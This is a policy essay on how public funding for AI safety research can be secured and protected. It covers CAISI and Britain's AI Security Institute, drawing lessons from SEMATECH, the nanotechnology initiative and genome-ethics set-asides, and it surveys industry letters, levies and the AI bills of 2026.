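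When the Pentagon released SEMATECH's first $100 million in May 1988, the plan was for companies to take over the full cost later, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Defense Dept. Hands Over $100 Million to Sematech* (1988). In 1992 DARPA said the industry should bear the main responsibility. It proposed $80 million a year, but after the first year SEMATECH would have to compete with other companies and universities for the money. Ten of the twelve remaining members told GAO they were unwilling to pay more to fill the gap. Congress kept funding SEMATECH, but in 1994, with the industry recovering, its board decided to stop taking federal money after 1996. The National Academies put the government's total investment at about $850 million.

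Congress had also expected the manufacturing centres to become self-supporting, but they depended on federal money and fought to keep it. The chip companies had other income and could do without their subsidy. Their enthusiasm for it lasted about as long as their trouble with Japan. It had revived by 2020, when their trade association, the Semiconductor Industry Association, published *The Importance of Federal Semiconductor R&D Funding*, which called for more federal research. Congress passed the CHIPS and Science Act two years later.

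### Who would want the research

AI could in principle produce a broader alliance than chips did. Developers lose sales and face lawsuits when their models fail. Businesses that buy AI can't easily check it, insurers can't price a risk that nobody has measured, and armed forces can't depend on a system that behaves unpredictably. Each would gain from better safety research but none wants to pay for all of it, so they have reason to join in asking the government to fund it.

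The last step assumes that they can't get what they need more easily in some other way. Mostly they can.

The leading developers don't need public money. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* puts CAISI's funding for the year at about $15 million, with $10 million from Congress and the rest from half of a two-year $10 million loan from a federal technology fund. A company that spends billions on training models could easily match that. Developers also have good reasons to do alignment research themselves. They have the unreleased models, and making a model follow its users' intentions more reliably usually makes it a better product.

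Working alone, AI developers can't produce test results that outsiders believe. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* gave a similar reason for creating a public body, saying that developers might do their own safety research but there was no common standard for its quality or consistency.

| What a developer might want | Can it provide this itself? | Does it need long-term alignment research? |
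|---|---|---|
| Common tests for dangerous capabilities | Not credibly | Only in part |
| Technical standards that rivals also follow | No | Little, for now |
| One federal office to deal with | No | No |
| Methods for controlling much more capable models | Yes, at the leading laboratories | Yes |

The wish for one federal office is probably the strongest of these. The Center for AI Policy's *It's Time for Congress to Support the AI Safety Institute* (2024) describes an October 2024 White House memorandum that made the institute the main federal contact for developers that volunteered their models for testing. OpenAI and Anthropic already had testing agreements with it. SiliconANGLE's *Google, Microsoft and xAI agree to allow government safety checks* (2026) reports that those three companies agreed in May 2026 to share unreleased models with CAISI. The alternative had become less attractive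 by then. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) noted in August that three states had passed their own laws on safety frameworks for the most advanced models, and that the administration was regularly stopping releases on criteria it hadn't specified. But CAISI can meet the demand for a single office by testing models competently, without doing any long-term research.

Business customers have a more direct interest in independent tests, since they have to choose between products they didn't build. Mastercard and the National Retail Federation acted on this interest by signing the 2024 letter asking for more money for NIST's AI work. For most customers, though, AI safety is a small part of a purchasing decision, and they can demand a guarantee from the seller or change suppliers. They also face Olson's free-rider problem, because a retailer that doesn't lobby still gets the published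 test results.

Insurers seem the most natural supporters, but none signed any of the company letters described below. They have long paid for safety tests. American fire insurers backed the young Underwriters Laboratories in the 1890s because they needed to know which electrical goods would start fires, and car insurers have funded their own crash research since 1959. In both cases they paid for a private body instead of lobbying for a public one. Insurers can also refuse to cover a risk they can't measure, and some American insurers began seeking permission to exclude AI-related claims in 2025. Such exclusions could still help indirectly, if developers who couldn't get cover then wanted public tests to reassure their insurers.

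The case for defence buyers is stronger. The Defense Department bought only a small share of the industry's chips, yet it paid half of SEMATECH's costs because its weapons depended on them. It has the same reason to care whether an enemy can trick an AI system. But it has DARPA and its own laboratories, so its demand is more likely to increase their budgets than CAISI's. It would also probably favour research on military systems, some of it secret.

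### What companies have asked Congress for

The largest developers gave their clearest support in October 2024. The trade association ITI (Information Technology Industry Council) and Americans for Responsible Innovation (2024) led a letter urging congressional leaders to authorise the AI Safety Institute before the end of the year. Its 66 signers included 38 companies, among them the defence contractors Lockheed Martin and Palantir and every leading American developer except xAI. Software, consumer electronics and retail associations also signed. The letter mentioned "necessary resources" but gave no figure, and Congress adjourned without authorising the institute.

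The table compares it with two letters about funding, one from the Federation of American Scientists in 2024 and one from Americans for Responsible Innovation in 2026.

| Company | April 2024: fund NIST's $48 million AI request | October 2024: authorise the institute | April 2026: more money for NIST and CAISI |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Signed | Signed | No |
| Microsoft | Signed | Signed | No |
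| Amazon | Signed | Signed | No |
| IBM | Signed | Signed | No |
| Anthropic | No | Signed | No |
| Google | No | Signed | No |
| Meta | No | Signed | No |
| Workday | Signed | No | Signed |

Only four companies signed in 2026, and all four had also signed in April 2024. Workday sells software that employers use to manage and hire staff. Trustible, which sells tools for managing AI risks, stands to gain directly if more businesses adopt NIST's standards. The other two, Imbue and Leela AI, are small AI companies.

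A missing signature is weak evidence of a company's position, because it is unclear which companies the organisers asked, and companies may leave such letters to their trade associations. Still, supporting authorisation doesn't compete with a company's other requests to appropriators. Even in 2024, not all of the seven companies that supported establishing the institute in law also asked for its funding.

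Trade associations have been steadier in their support. *Future of AI Innovation* (2026), released by Senator Young's office in February, collected endorsements for a Senate bill to authorise CAISI. In its endorsement, the Software & Information Industry Association, which also signed the April letter, complained that Britain's institute had ten times CAISI's staff and funding. None of the endorsements came from a leading developer.

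OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft have said much more about CAISI's role than about its budget. In submissions to the White House in March 2025, Anthropic asked the government to preserve the institute, and OpenAI asked for a single federal contact and protection from state laws. By August 2026, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had each published a blueprint for federal legislation, according to Americans for Responsible Innovation. None of the four companies appears to have publicly pressed appropriators for a particular sum for CAISI. OpenAI has been more vocal about computing power. Its letter on what it calls "strategic compute" urged the government to secure a standing supply of chips, data centres and operators for running advanced models, and said that a one-time funding request wouldn't be enough. The government may well need this capacity, but OpenAI could also benefit commercially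 if its models run on it.

Lobbying disclosures don't show what companies want in private. OpenAI, Anthropic and the chip designer Nvidia spent about $7.5 million on federal lobbying between July and September 2026, 61 per cent more than a year earlier, according to the Project On Government Oversight's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026). That is three-quarters of the maximum Congress allowed CAISI for the whole year. Federal filings list the issues and bills a lobbyist worked on, but they don't split the spending among them or give the client's position. A filing that names a bill to write CAISI into law could come from a company that wants the office to grow or from one that wants to weaken the rest of the bill.

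That matters because Congress may settle CAISI's future as part of a larger bargain. Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, drafted a framework that would make CAISI permanent and pre-empt many state AI laws, as Roll Call reported in June. Companies have an obvious reason to want the pre-emption, but the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* describes industry objections to the audits and data-sharing. Yet the audits would do more than any letter to create a need for public research. Obernolte's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would give a new Commerce Department official 180 days to set minimum requirements for assessing the largest developers' precautions. Someone would have to know by then what a good assessment looks like, and developers facing fines would want the government to know too.

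### Could the funders control the research?

If companies became CAISI's main defenders in Congress, the office would depend on the goodwill of the companies whose products it tests. Even without a threat, its managers might avoid embarrassing those companies or choose to study the dangers the companies find convenient. This risk would be greatest if the office had no other supporters.

Standards bodies have faced this problem for more than a century. NIST has worked closely with manufacturers since 1901 without becoming known as subservient to them, and its lack of power to regulate them reduces conflict. Private bodies that write technical standards commonly limit how many committee votes any one interest can hold, publish drafts for comment and hear appeals. SEMATECH's one-company, one-vote rule served a similar purpose. The FRONTIER Act includes some similar safeguards. It would bar auditors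 and developers from holding financial interests in each other and require the organisations licensed to assess the largest developers to report their funding sources, though developers could still pay their auditors.

This reply works better for ordinary standards than for AI. A committee on electrical plugs includes buyers, insurers and dozens of manufacturers, any of whom can test a plug. Only a handful of companies have the most advanced models, and a government tester needs their permission to examine one before release. Britain's institute has this problem even though it is publicly funded. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a research group, found that the British institute had built excellent technical capacity but still relied on voluntary cooperation from companies, according to MLex's *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* (2026). A legal right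 to examine models would probably protect a public tester's independence more than any rule about who lobbies for its budget.

Pressure on the office could come from the White House as well as from companies. In November 2026, PBS News's *AP sources* (2026) said that the office's staff were informally reporting to the White House, and that this had raised concerns about their independence. The story used a newer name for the office, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). If developers come to see the office's tests as political, they will have less reason to defend it.

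### Making developers pay

A levy would raise money from developers whether or not they want the research. It would also address the free-riding that troubled SEMATECH, since companies couldn't opt out of paying.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, covers developers of AI models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Covered developers with annual revenue above $500 million must pay a share of what the state spends on running the law. Those that don't pay face a penalty of $1,000 a day on top of the bill, according to the law firm Davis Polk. The New York Department of Financial Services, which will collect the money, already runs entirely on charges to the banks, insurers and other firms it supervises. But research isn't mentioned among the purposes of the RAISE charge.

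At the federal level, ControlAI, a campaign group that wants the government to license advanced developers, has suggested funding an AI safety institute from fees like those the Food and Drug Administration charges drug companies. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, estimates that even a limited CAISI needs $26 million a year. Five developers could cover that with about $5 million each, well within the range that SEMATECH's members were paying in 1992. OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia would spend more than $26 million a year on lobbying if they kept up their pace from the third quarter of 2026.

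Congress has to approve the use of drug fees in each year's spending law, so with a similar levy CAISI would still need supporters on the appropriations committees. Appropriators could also cut its ordinary budget by the amount the levy raised. The drug-fee law guards against this by allowing the fees only if Congress keeps its own contribution above a set level. The FDA also negotiates its performance goals with the industry every five years, which gives companies a say in how the agency works. A research levy could avoid that by fixing the charge in law and letting scientists choose the projects.

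Senators have proposed other uses for the same money. In 2026 Ron Wyden proposed a new excise tax, with some of the proceeds going to displaced workers. Elizabeth Warren called for taxing AI companies partly on their energy use and investing the money in workers. Bernie Sanders proposed a one-time 50 per cent tax that would give Americans shares in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI (Fortune, 2026). By comparison, $26 million for testing is a trivial request. Developers might welcome a small charge with a clear purpose if they thought it would weaken the case for a large one, but they could also fear that any federal charge would grow.

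## Champions inside agencies and ministries

Government officials wrote the request to more than double CAISI's budget, and drafts of the president's budget stay confidential until it goes to Congress. An agency champion, meaning an official or minister who builds a programme and defends it from inside government, can therefore secure or lose its funding before any lobbyist sees a figure. Anyone who wanted a new programme in NIST's 2028 request had reason to find an ally inside the agency by June 2026, when NIST was already preparing that request.

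Federal law limits how officials can campaign for their own budgets, but they can hold workshops where scientists and companies agree on what research the country needs, and those people can then talk to Congress. Officials also decide which projects to start with, and a shrewd one picks something that will finish soon and that outsiders will notice. Above all, a career official may stay for thirty years, while a cabinet secretary rarely lasts more than four.

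### How agencies gain independence

In *The Forging of Bureaucratic Autonomy* (2001), the political scientist Daniel Carpenter asks why some American departments came to make their own policy between 1862 and 1928 while others only carried out policy made by others. He calls an agency autonomous when it keeps doing what its officials want and politicians, interest groups and courts don't stop it. The Post Office and the Department of Agriculture gained this autonomy, but the Interior Department mostly did not.

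Carpenter argues that this takes officials with aims of their own, the ability to achieve them, and a reputation for doing so among many different groups. The variety of the groups matters as much as their number. An agency with one kind of supporter tends to end up serving it, and politicians can dismiss its pleas as self-interest. If farmers, doctors and women's clubs in both parties all value an agency, a politician who attacks it will offend people in all of these groups.

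Harvey Wiley, the Agriculture Department's chief chemist, built support of this kind. In 1902 he began feeding common food preservatives to young volunteers, whom newspapers called the "poison squad", and he spent years speaking to doctors, state food inspectors and women's clubs. In 1906 Congress passed the first general federal law on food and drug purity and gave his bureau much of the enforcement work. The Post Office began delivering mail to farms as an experiment in 1896. Farmers who had the service wanted to keep it, and their neighbours petitioned Congress for it.

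In *Reputation and Public Administration*, Carpenter and Krause (2012) define an agency's reputation as what its audiences believe about its abilities, intentions, history and mission. CAISI has some of the right audiences. Five leading developers have agreed to let it test their models, and the House Science Committee voted unanimously to write it into law, according to FedScoop. But two administrations have given the office different missions, so its audiences may reasonably wonder what its intentions are. It also lacks the regular contact with voters that the Post Office had through home delivery six days a week.

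### An engineer at the National Science Foundation

Mihail Roco, a mechanical engineer at the NSF, is a modern example closer to AI safety in scale. In 1990 he entered an internal NSF competition with a proposal for research on making very small particles. He won about $3 million a year for six years, as he recalled in Omni Nano's *Exclusive Interview with Dr. Mike Roco of the U.S. NSF*. While running that programme, he came to think that chemists, physicists and biologists were all studying how matter behaves at roughly 1 to 100 nanometres (billionths of a metre).

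In 1996, officials from several agencies that funded nanotechnology research began meeting to exchange information. The White House made these meetings a formal working group in 1998. In January 1999 the group brought together about 150 experts from universities, companies and government to write a research agenda. On 10 March 1999, Mihail Roco proposed a national initiative at the White House on behalf of eight departments and agencies, according to his *National Nanotechnology Initiative at twenty years* (2023). People at first considered it a "very long shot", according to *Mihail C. Roco Named*, an NSF profile.

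Roco's proposal also had champions in the White House. One was Neal Lane, the president's science adviser, who had run the NSF until 1998. Another was Thomas Kalil, an economic adviser. Lane and Kalil (2005), in *The National Nanotechnology Initiative*, describe what they did:

- They told the science agencies to ask for more nanotechnology money than the budget office's guidance allowed, and promised to fight for the increases.
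- They worked with the budget office's career staff on a rationale for the spending.
- They and the researchers chose goals that anyone could picture, such as storing the Library of Congress in a device the size of a sugar cube.

AIP's *White House and Congress Show Support for Nanotechnology* reported interest from both branches by July 1999. President Clinton announced the National Nanotechnology Initiative in January 2000 and asked Congress to raise spending from $270 million to $495 million. Industry and Newt Gingrich, the former Republican Speaker, helped secure $422 million from Congress. About two-thirds of the money went to university researchers, who then had a reason to defend the funding.

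The National Nanotechnology Initiative outlived the administration that started it. A Republican and a Democrat led a Senate caucus that helped pass a supporting law in 2003, and President George W. Bush signed it. Lane and Kalil thought the law's main practical effect had been more reviews and reports. Its spending authorisations ran out after fiscal 2008, and bills to renew them failed, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The National Nanotechnology Initiative*. Funding continued anyway, and Roco puts the total at about $40 billion by 2023.

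This account comes largely from the champions, who had good reason to remember their own part as decisive. IBM researchers had spelled out the company's name with 35 atoms years before, and other governments were getting interested, so the US government would probably have increased its spending on nanotechnology even without Roco. It might not have done so through one coordinated programme, or as early as 2001. Nanotechnology was also easy to promote because it promised new industries and met very little opposition.

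### CAISI's friends in the administration

Michael Kratsios now has Lane's old job. In July 2026 he told the House that CAISI could use more resources and that he wanted an organisation that could attract talented people for "tours of duty", short spells in government before they return to better-paid work.

That support was useful but fell well short of what Lane did. Kratsios gave no figure, and he can't pay for CAISI from his office's budget, because the office has about 33 staff and $8 million a year, according to the House Science Committee. Still, a committee member who wants to spend more on CAISI can now quote the president's adviser.

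Tours of duty would help CAISI hire people who know how the newest models work, but they would not produce another Roco, who spent nine years at the NSF between his first proposal and his White House presentation and was still there in 2023. CAISI could get both kinds of staff by rotating its testers while keeping a few permanent managers who know the budget process. So far it has had little continuity at the top. Elizabeth Kelly, its first director, left in February 2025, weeks after the change of administration. The Senate confirmed NIST's current director, Arvind Raman, on 18 May 2026, after the 2027 request had gone to Congress, so the 2028 request will be the first he can shape from the beginning.

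The president's 2027 budget request makes CAISI's increase harder to defend because it would also cut NIST deeply and the NSF by more than half. A physicist could easily conclude that AI was taking the money. Clinton, by contrast, presented nanotechnology as the centrepiece of a nearly $3 billion increase for research, so scientists in other fields had a reason to support it.

Kratsios is also no champion of university research on AI safety, much of which depends on NSF grants. When legislators asked him about nearly $1 billion in grants that the NSF was holding up, he said he wasn't aware of the details, Kovac reported. He also defended a proposed rule that would let political appointees, instead of scientific reviewers, choose which projects to fund. An administration can generously fund a testing office it controls and still reduce the independent research that good tests depend on.

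### Britain's institute under three prime ministers

Britain's AI Security Institute, called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025, is hard to explain if research funding needs an organised constituency. It has never had the support of a network of local centres or anything like a patients' lobby. Think tanks have supported public work on AI safety, and ControlAI has won the backing of more than 100 British parliamentarians, but mainly for regulating advanced AI rather than for the institute's budget.

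Champions also matter more in Britain because Parliament has less influence over spending. The Treasury sets departments' budgets for several years at a time, ministers divide the money, and the House of Commons almost never changes the result. An official who persuades the prime minister and the Treasury has little need for support from a parliamentary committee.

| Date | Prime minister | Money for the institute |
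|---|---|---|
| April 2023 | Rishi Sunak, Conservative | £100 million for a taskforce, which became the institute that November |
| 2025/26 | Keir Starmer, Labour | £66 million for the year |
| June 2025 | Keir Starmer, Labour | £240 million for the four years from April 2026 |
| October 2026 | Andy Burnham, Labour | An additional £120 million |

Civil Service World's *Spending Review* is the source for the £240 million, and HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026) is the source for the latest increase. Even before that increase, the institute was due to receive £60 million a year (about $80 million), roughly seven times what NIST counts as CAISI's budget.

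The institute's funding has survived two changes of prime minister, one of which also changed the governing party. In August 2024 the new Labour government shelved £1.3 billion of computing projects that its predecessors had announced, including a supercomputer in Edinburgh, saying that the Conservatives had never set aside the money. The university and Scottish politicians protested, and ministers revived the supercomputer ten months later. But Labour kept funding the institute, perhaps partly because it was so cheap. Its £66 million was less than half of one per cent of its department's research budget.

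Some of its insiders also stayed. Henry de Zoete advised Sunak on AI in Downing Street and now runs the institute with Nate Burnikell under a Labour government. Jade Leung, who helped set up the institute, was both its chief technology officer and the prime minister's adviser on AI until the end of September 2026. Because she held both posts, she could explain the institute's findings to the prime minister without going through a department. She then moved to a smaller role as vice-chair for personal reasons, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026), and the government had yet to name a new adviser.

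The institute kept its access. At the end of November its two directors warned Burnham in *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026) that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that nobody can reliably show they will work on more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). Burnham had the letter published the same day he called for an international agreement on human control of AI. He also announced a Cabinet committee on AI that he would chair, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026).

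The institute's champions had kept it alive but had not won it a growing share of the department's research funding. Under plans that the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology published in October 2025, the institute's budget would have fallen from £66 million to £60 million and then stayed flat until 2030, just enough "to maintain current operations" (DSIT, 2025). The department's overall research budget was due to grow faster than inflation.

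Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* links the institute's extra £120 million to the security incidents involving OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. If the Treasury spreads the money over the three years from April 2027, the institute will have about £100 million a year. Although the institute was well placed to benefit from the alarm over these incidents, it got less than a third of the £415 million package. The rest went to biosecurity, which got £165 million, including funding for a laboratory that will use AI to detect biological threats, and to two cyber-defence projects, which got £130 million.

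### Grants with other people's money

The institute also funds outside researchers, which could give it more defenders. In July 2025 it launched the Alignment Project, a £15 million research fund whose backers included Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, the charity Schmidt Sciences and Canada's AI safety institute. OpenAI and Microsoft joined in February 2026, and the fund grew to £27 million. Its first grants went to 60 projects in eight countries.

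A minister who cancelled the fund would annoy an allied government, some of the world's richest companies and researchers at dozens of institutions. This resembles the varied support Carpenter described, although many of the researchers live abroad and have no British MP to complain to. Co-funding can also weaken the case for public money, because a Treasury official looking for savings may ask why the companies can't pay for all of it.

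Canada's own commitment is smaller. In 2024, Justin Trudeau's government announced C$50 million over five years for its AI safety institute. The institute was still backing joint work with Britain after Mark Carney succeeded Trudeau in March 2025, but the two men belong to the same party, so the handover was only a mild test of the institute's political support.

Britain's other large public programme is Safeguarded AI, at the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which funds risky research with unusual freedom from ministers. The £59 million programme aims to build a "gatekeeper" for AI systems that control things such as power grids. Researchers write a mathematical model of the grid and a precise statement of what would count as unsafe. The gatekeeper allows an action the AI proposes only with a proof that the action is safe or that the chance of harm is below a set limit.

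Under the 2022 law that created ARIA, ministers can't dissolve it for ten years, a protection the AI Security Institute lacks. ARIA's main champion, Boris Johnson's adviser Dominic Cummings, left Downing Street before the law reached Parliament, yet the agency has prospered under governments of both parties. Its budget is due to rise from £184 million in 2025/26 to £400 million in 2029/30. But the law doesn't protect ARIA's research on AI safety. ARIA hires programme directors for a few years at a time and expects them to drop work that isn't succeeding, so its Safeguarded AI programme could end even while the agency's budget grows.

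### What could end the British money

The AI Security Institute has no statute of its own, and a minister could shrink it without a vote in Parliament. DSIT described its figures as only a guide and said it would move money away from work that wasn't delivering results. A department short of cash mid-year might do that quietly.

Losing access to the newest models would do more damage. Companies share them voluntarily, and most of the institute's reputation rests on what it finds in them. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) credits the institute with finding dozens of vulnerabilities before models were released, but warns that this voluntary access is under threat. If a leading American developer stopped cooperating, perhaps because the US government wanted CAISI to do the testing, British ministers would soon ask what they were getting for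 their £60 million. In November 2026, the Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* listed the lack of a legal right to examine models among ten gaps in British AI policy, and said the institute's access to talent and the companies' cooperation both needed protecting.

The institute has been slow to court that committee. In September the committee's chair complained in a letter to de Zoete that a meeting request had gone unconfirmed for almost two months (Business and Trade Committee, 2026). The committee still praised the institute's work in November, so the delay did no obvious harm. But select committees are among the few British bodies that can publicly question ministers about a funding cut, so neglecting them is risky for an institute without a lobby.

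Both prime ministers who inherited the institute had their own reasons to keep it. Starmer's government wanted a security agency with good relations with the AI companies, and Burnham took office as AI incidents were becoming front-page news. No one yet knows how the institute would fare under a prime minister who found it expensive or embarrassing. The next general election is due by August 2029, a few months before the Treasury would normally settle budgets for the years after 2030.

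## A share of a competitiveness bill or a separate budget line

A British minister can fund the AI Security Institute by putting a figure in a department's plan. Supporters of CAISI, its American counterpart, have to get its money through Congress, where they can ask for a separate budget line or include the funding in a larger bill with broader support. Including it in a larger bill, known in Washington as bundling, helps most when legislators would never vote on the research on its own, but it also makes the money harder to track afterwards.

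### Four arrangements

Congress can write a research topic into its laws and reports in several ways, and under each one the topic's funding can shrink by a different route without a vote to cut it.

| Arrangement | What Congress writes | Example | How it can shrink quietly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mention in a broad bill | A topic in a list, with no sum | Interpretability among CAISI's proposed duties | The agency works on other topics |
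| Set-aside | A fixed share of a larger budget | 5 per cent of genome research money for ethical and social questions | The larger budget falls, or officials relabel other work |
| Line in report language | A sum in committee text | "No less than" $55 million for NIST's AI work | The sum stays flat while prices rise |
| Dedicated line in law | A sum in the statute, for one purpose | $175 million for the manufacturing centres | Officials delay the payments |

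At present CAISI has a weak line in report language, since "up to" $10 million sets no minimum.

### The case for each

The argument for bundling goes like this:

1. Hardly any member of Congress will vote for a bill because it contains $20 million for AI safety research.
2. Many will vote for a bill that contains factories, weapons or money for local colleges.
3. A member who dislikes the research will seldom reject all the rest to stop it.
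4. So the research is more likely to become law inside such a bill than alone.

The National AI Initiative Act of 2020, which several of the 2026 bills would amend, became law as part of the annual defence bill. President Trump vetoed that bill over social media law and the names of military bases, neither of which concerned AI research, and Congress overrode him.

Step 3 fails if the larger bill contains something that supporters of the research can't accept. The conclusion also covers only whether the bill becomes law, and Congress can later appropriate less than the law authorises. The 2020 act authorised $93.7 million for NIST's AI work in fiscal 2025, but for fiscal 2026 appropriators set a minimum of $55 million.

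The argument for a separate line starts from what happens after the bill passes:

1. Supporters can defend only money that they can follow.
2. A named sum makes a cut obvious in the year it happens.
3. Supporters who see a cut will organise against it.
4. Legislators will then restore the money.

The first two steps are sound, but the other two assume the programme already has a constituency. A named sum is also easier for opponents to find. The manufacturing centres, which have support in every state, could survive that. A programme without such broad support might be safer where fewer people notice it, at least while it is small.

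### A fixed share of genome research

In October 1988 James Watson, one of the discoverers of DNA's structure, took charge of genome research at NIH and announced that part of the budget would go to studying the ethical and social effects of the research. Congress hadn't asked for this. Watson began with about 3 per cent, and in 1993 Congress wrote a minimum of 5 per cent into law.

The ethics money then grew because NIH's spending on the Human Genome Project rose, from about $60 million in fiscal 1990 to $373 million in fiscal 2003. A 5 per cent share would have been worth $3 million at the start and about $19 million at the end, whereas $3 million that only kept up with inflation would have reached about $4 million. Bioethicists could hardly have won a sixfold increase by lobbying for it themselves. The ethics research programme outlasted the project and informed the debate that led to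 a 2008 law against genetic discrimination.

Watson's promise cost little and gave him an answer to critics who feared what employers and insurers would do with genetic data. An AI programme with similar critics might make the same bargain. Five per cent of the $655.2 million that the NSF requested for AI in fiscal 2027 would be about $33 million. That is more than the administration wants for CAISI, and most of it could go to universities.

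But Watson was also offering a share of a popular budget that was growing fast. A fixed share shrinks when the budget does, so a fixed share of NIST's budget would have been a bad deal for CAISI in 2027, when the president wanted CAISI to grow and the rest of NIST to shrink. The 1993 law also lets the genome institute's director skip the minimum in any year by certifying to Congress that too few good proposals arrived.

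### Nanotechnology's safety research

The National Nanotechnology Initiative reserved no fixed share of its budget for safety. Each agency decided how much to spend on environmental, health and safety research, and the initiative published the total. In 2005 Environmental Defense, a campaign group, asked for at least $100 million a year for this research. That June its president, Fred Krupp, and DuPont's chief executive, Chad Holliday, jointly argued for more risk research in the *Wall Street Journal*. Companies and environmental groups then lobbied Congress together. The companies had seen what public distrust did to genetically modified food, and they didn't want to discover a hazard after building factories.

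| Fiscal year | All nanotechnology, $ million | Safety research, $ million | Safety's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2006 | 1,351 | 38 | 2.8% |
| 2008 | 1,554 | 68 | 4.4% |
| 2012 | 1,857 | 103 | 5.5% |

So the campaigners got their $100 million after about seven years, without a dedicated budget line. They didn't get the guaranteed 10 per cent share that some had also sought. It is hard to know how much of the rise they caused, because nanomaterials were reaching shops by then, and the agencies responsible for workplaces and the environment had their own reasons to study them.

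The early figures were also too high. In 2008 GAO found that about 18 per cent of the safety money reported for 2006 had gone to projects that weren't mainly about safety. The Project on Emerging Nanotechnologies, a research group in Washington, applied a stricter test and counted only $13 million as highly relevant to the risks, which put safety's share at about 1 per cent.

This is a serious problem for any set-aside for AI safety research, because relabelling would be even easier. Work that makes a model more accurate usually makes it more reliable in some sense, so an official who needed to reach 5 per cent could find plenty of such projects. A useful set-aside would need a definition narrow enough to exclude ordinary product improvement, and an auditor outside the agency to check which projects were counted.

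### The CHIPS and Science Act

The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 provided $52.7 billion for semiconductors, including $39 billion in subsidies for factories and about $11 billion for the Commerce Department's semiconductor research. It also authorised large increases for the NSF, NIST and the Energy Department's research, but left the money to later appropriations bills.

The NSF figures show how much that difference mattered.

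| Fiscal year | Authorised, $ billion | Appropriated, $ billion | Share supplied |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 11.9 | 9.9 | 83% |
| 2024 | 15.6 | 9.1 | 58% |
| 2025 | 16.7 | 9.1 | 54% |
| 2026 | 17.8 | 8.8 | 49% |

Over four years Congress supplied about $25 billion less than it had authorised. The gap widened every year, partly because the authorised levels rose while the actual budget fell. A 2023 deal to limit federal spending made the targets harder to reach, so the shortfall doesn't mean that legislators were insincere when they voted for them. Still, the bill that scientists had helped to pass gave chip makers money, while most of the research funding it authorised depended on later votes in Congress.

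Even money that a law supplies isn't entirely safe. In August 2025 the Commerce Department took back as much as $7.4 billion from Natcast, a non-profit that was to run much of the chip research. Money in a larger bill may also be temporary. The federal BRAIN Initiative, for example, drew on a time-limited fund that ran down.

For AI safety, the size of a competitiveness bill matters less than which parts of it appropriate money. A $50 billion bill could mention safety research and still provide no money for it if the $50 billion is for data centres.

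### The bills of 2026

None of the main AI bills of 2026 would itself fund CAISI from general taxation. They differ in the spending they would authorize and in their other provisions.

| Bill | Main purpose | Money for CAISI | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| H.R. 9363, AI Security and Innovation Act | Write CAISI into law, without regulatory powers | $20 million a year, 2027–2032 | House Science Committee approved it 29–0 in June |
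| Great American AI Act | Rules for large developers, pre-emption of some state laws, workforce and research programmes | $100 million a year, 2027–2029, plus fees | Discussion draft, June |
| H.R. 9925, FRONTIER Act | Audits, incident reports and emergency orders | None in the sponsors' summary | Sent to two House committees in July |
| S. 3952, Future of AI Innovation Act | Voluntary standards, testbeds and research competitions | None in the section that creates the centre | Sent to the Senate Commerce Committee in February |
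| H.R. 8516, American Leadership in AI Act | A package of AI measures from deepfakes to teacher training | $10 million, 2027 only | Introduced |
| H.R. 2385, CREATE AI Act | Shared computing power and data for researchers | None | House Science Committee approved it 29–0 in June |

Another bill, H.R. 6402, would fund grants for AI safety research and comes closest to what university researchers need. It wasn't among the ten bills that the House Science Committee approved at its June session.

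The committee was more willing to give CAISI new duties than money. By voice vote, members added work on standards for AI agents, on explainability and interpretability research, and on tracking AI systems that do AI research themselves. Obernolte withdrew his $100 million amendment and another that would have lifted the limit on hiring technical experts at higher pay. Roll Call reported that the chairman, Brian Babin, a Texas Republican, also favoured a larger sum but wanted to avoid anything that might "undermine future progress on the bill". Babin was arguing for a small request, on the grounds that a bill nobody objects to can pass and its sponsors can raise the figure later.

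The House Science Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* (2026) would help a future constituency less than the unanimous vote suggests. It caps those expert hires at 15 and provides no grants for outside researchers. The director may publish CAISI's evaluations but doesn't have to, and needs a company's consent to release information it has shared. The text does require a yearly report on CAISI's budget, which would let supporters spot a cut, but the report goes to the science and commerce committees instead of the appropriators. The commerce secretary may also study how much funding CAISI needs, but this optional study is much weaker than the compulsory yearly estimate for Alzheimer's research.

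The law would also expire five years after it took effect. If the president signed it at the end of 2026, CAISI's legal basis would lapse about three months into fiscal 2032, the last year for which the bill authorises money.

The $100 million a year in the discussion draft of the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026) would have to cover much more than the $20 million would. The draft gives CAISI 27 numbered duties, including licensing the private auditors who would inspect large developers and keeping a list of occupations that need AI training. The larger sum therefore wouldn't buy five times as much safety research, and it might buy less than twice as much if the audits proved expensive.

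The draft would let CAISI charge auditors and the largest developers enough to recover its costs, and spend the money "without further appropriation", which the FDA cannot do with its drug fees. CAISI would then have an income even in a year when Congress gave it nothing, but that income would depend on the companies it oversees. The provision would last three years.

The U.S. House's *American Leadership in AI Act* (2026) shows how a small programme can be overlooked in a large bill. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat who had led a House task force on AI with Obernolte, introduced the bill. Its six titles cover subjects including intimate deepfakes, AI in health care, a tax credit for cybersecurity training and help for small businesses. The bill would authorise $10 million for CAISI for a single year, no more than its 2026 ceiling. A bill this broad also needs the cooperation of several committees,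 and the leaders of any one of them can delay it over a provision unrelated to CAISI.

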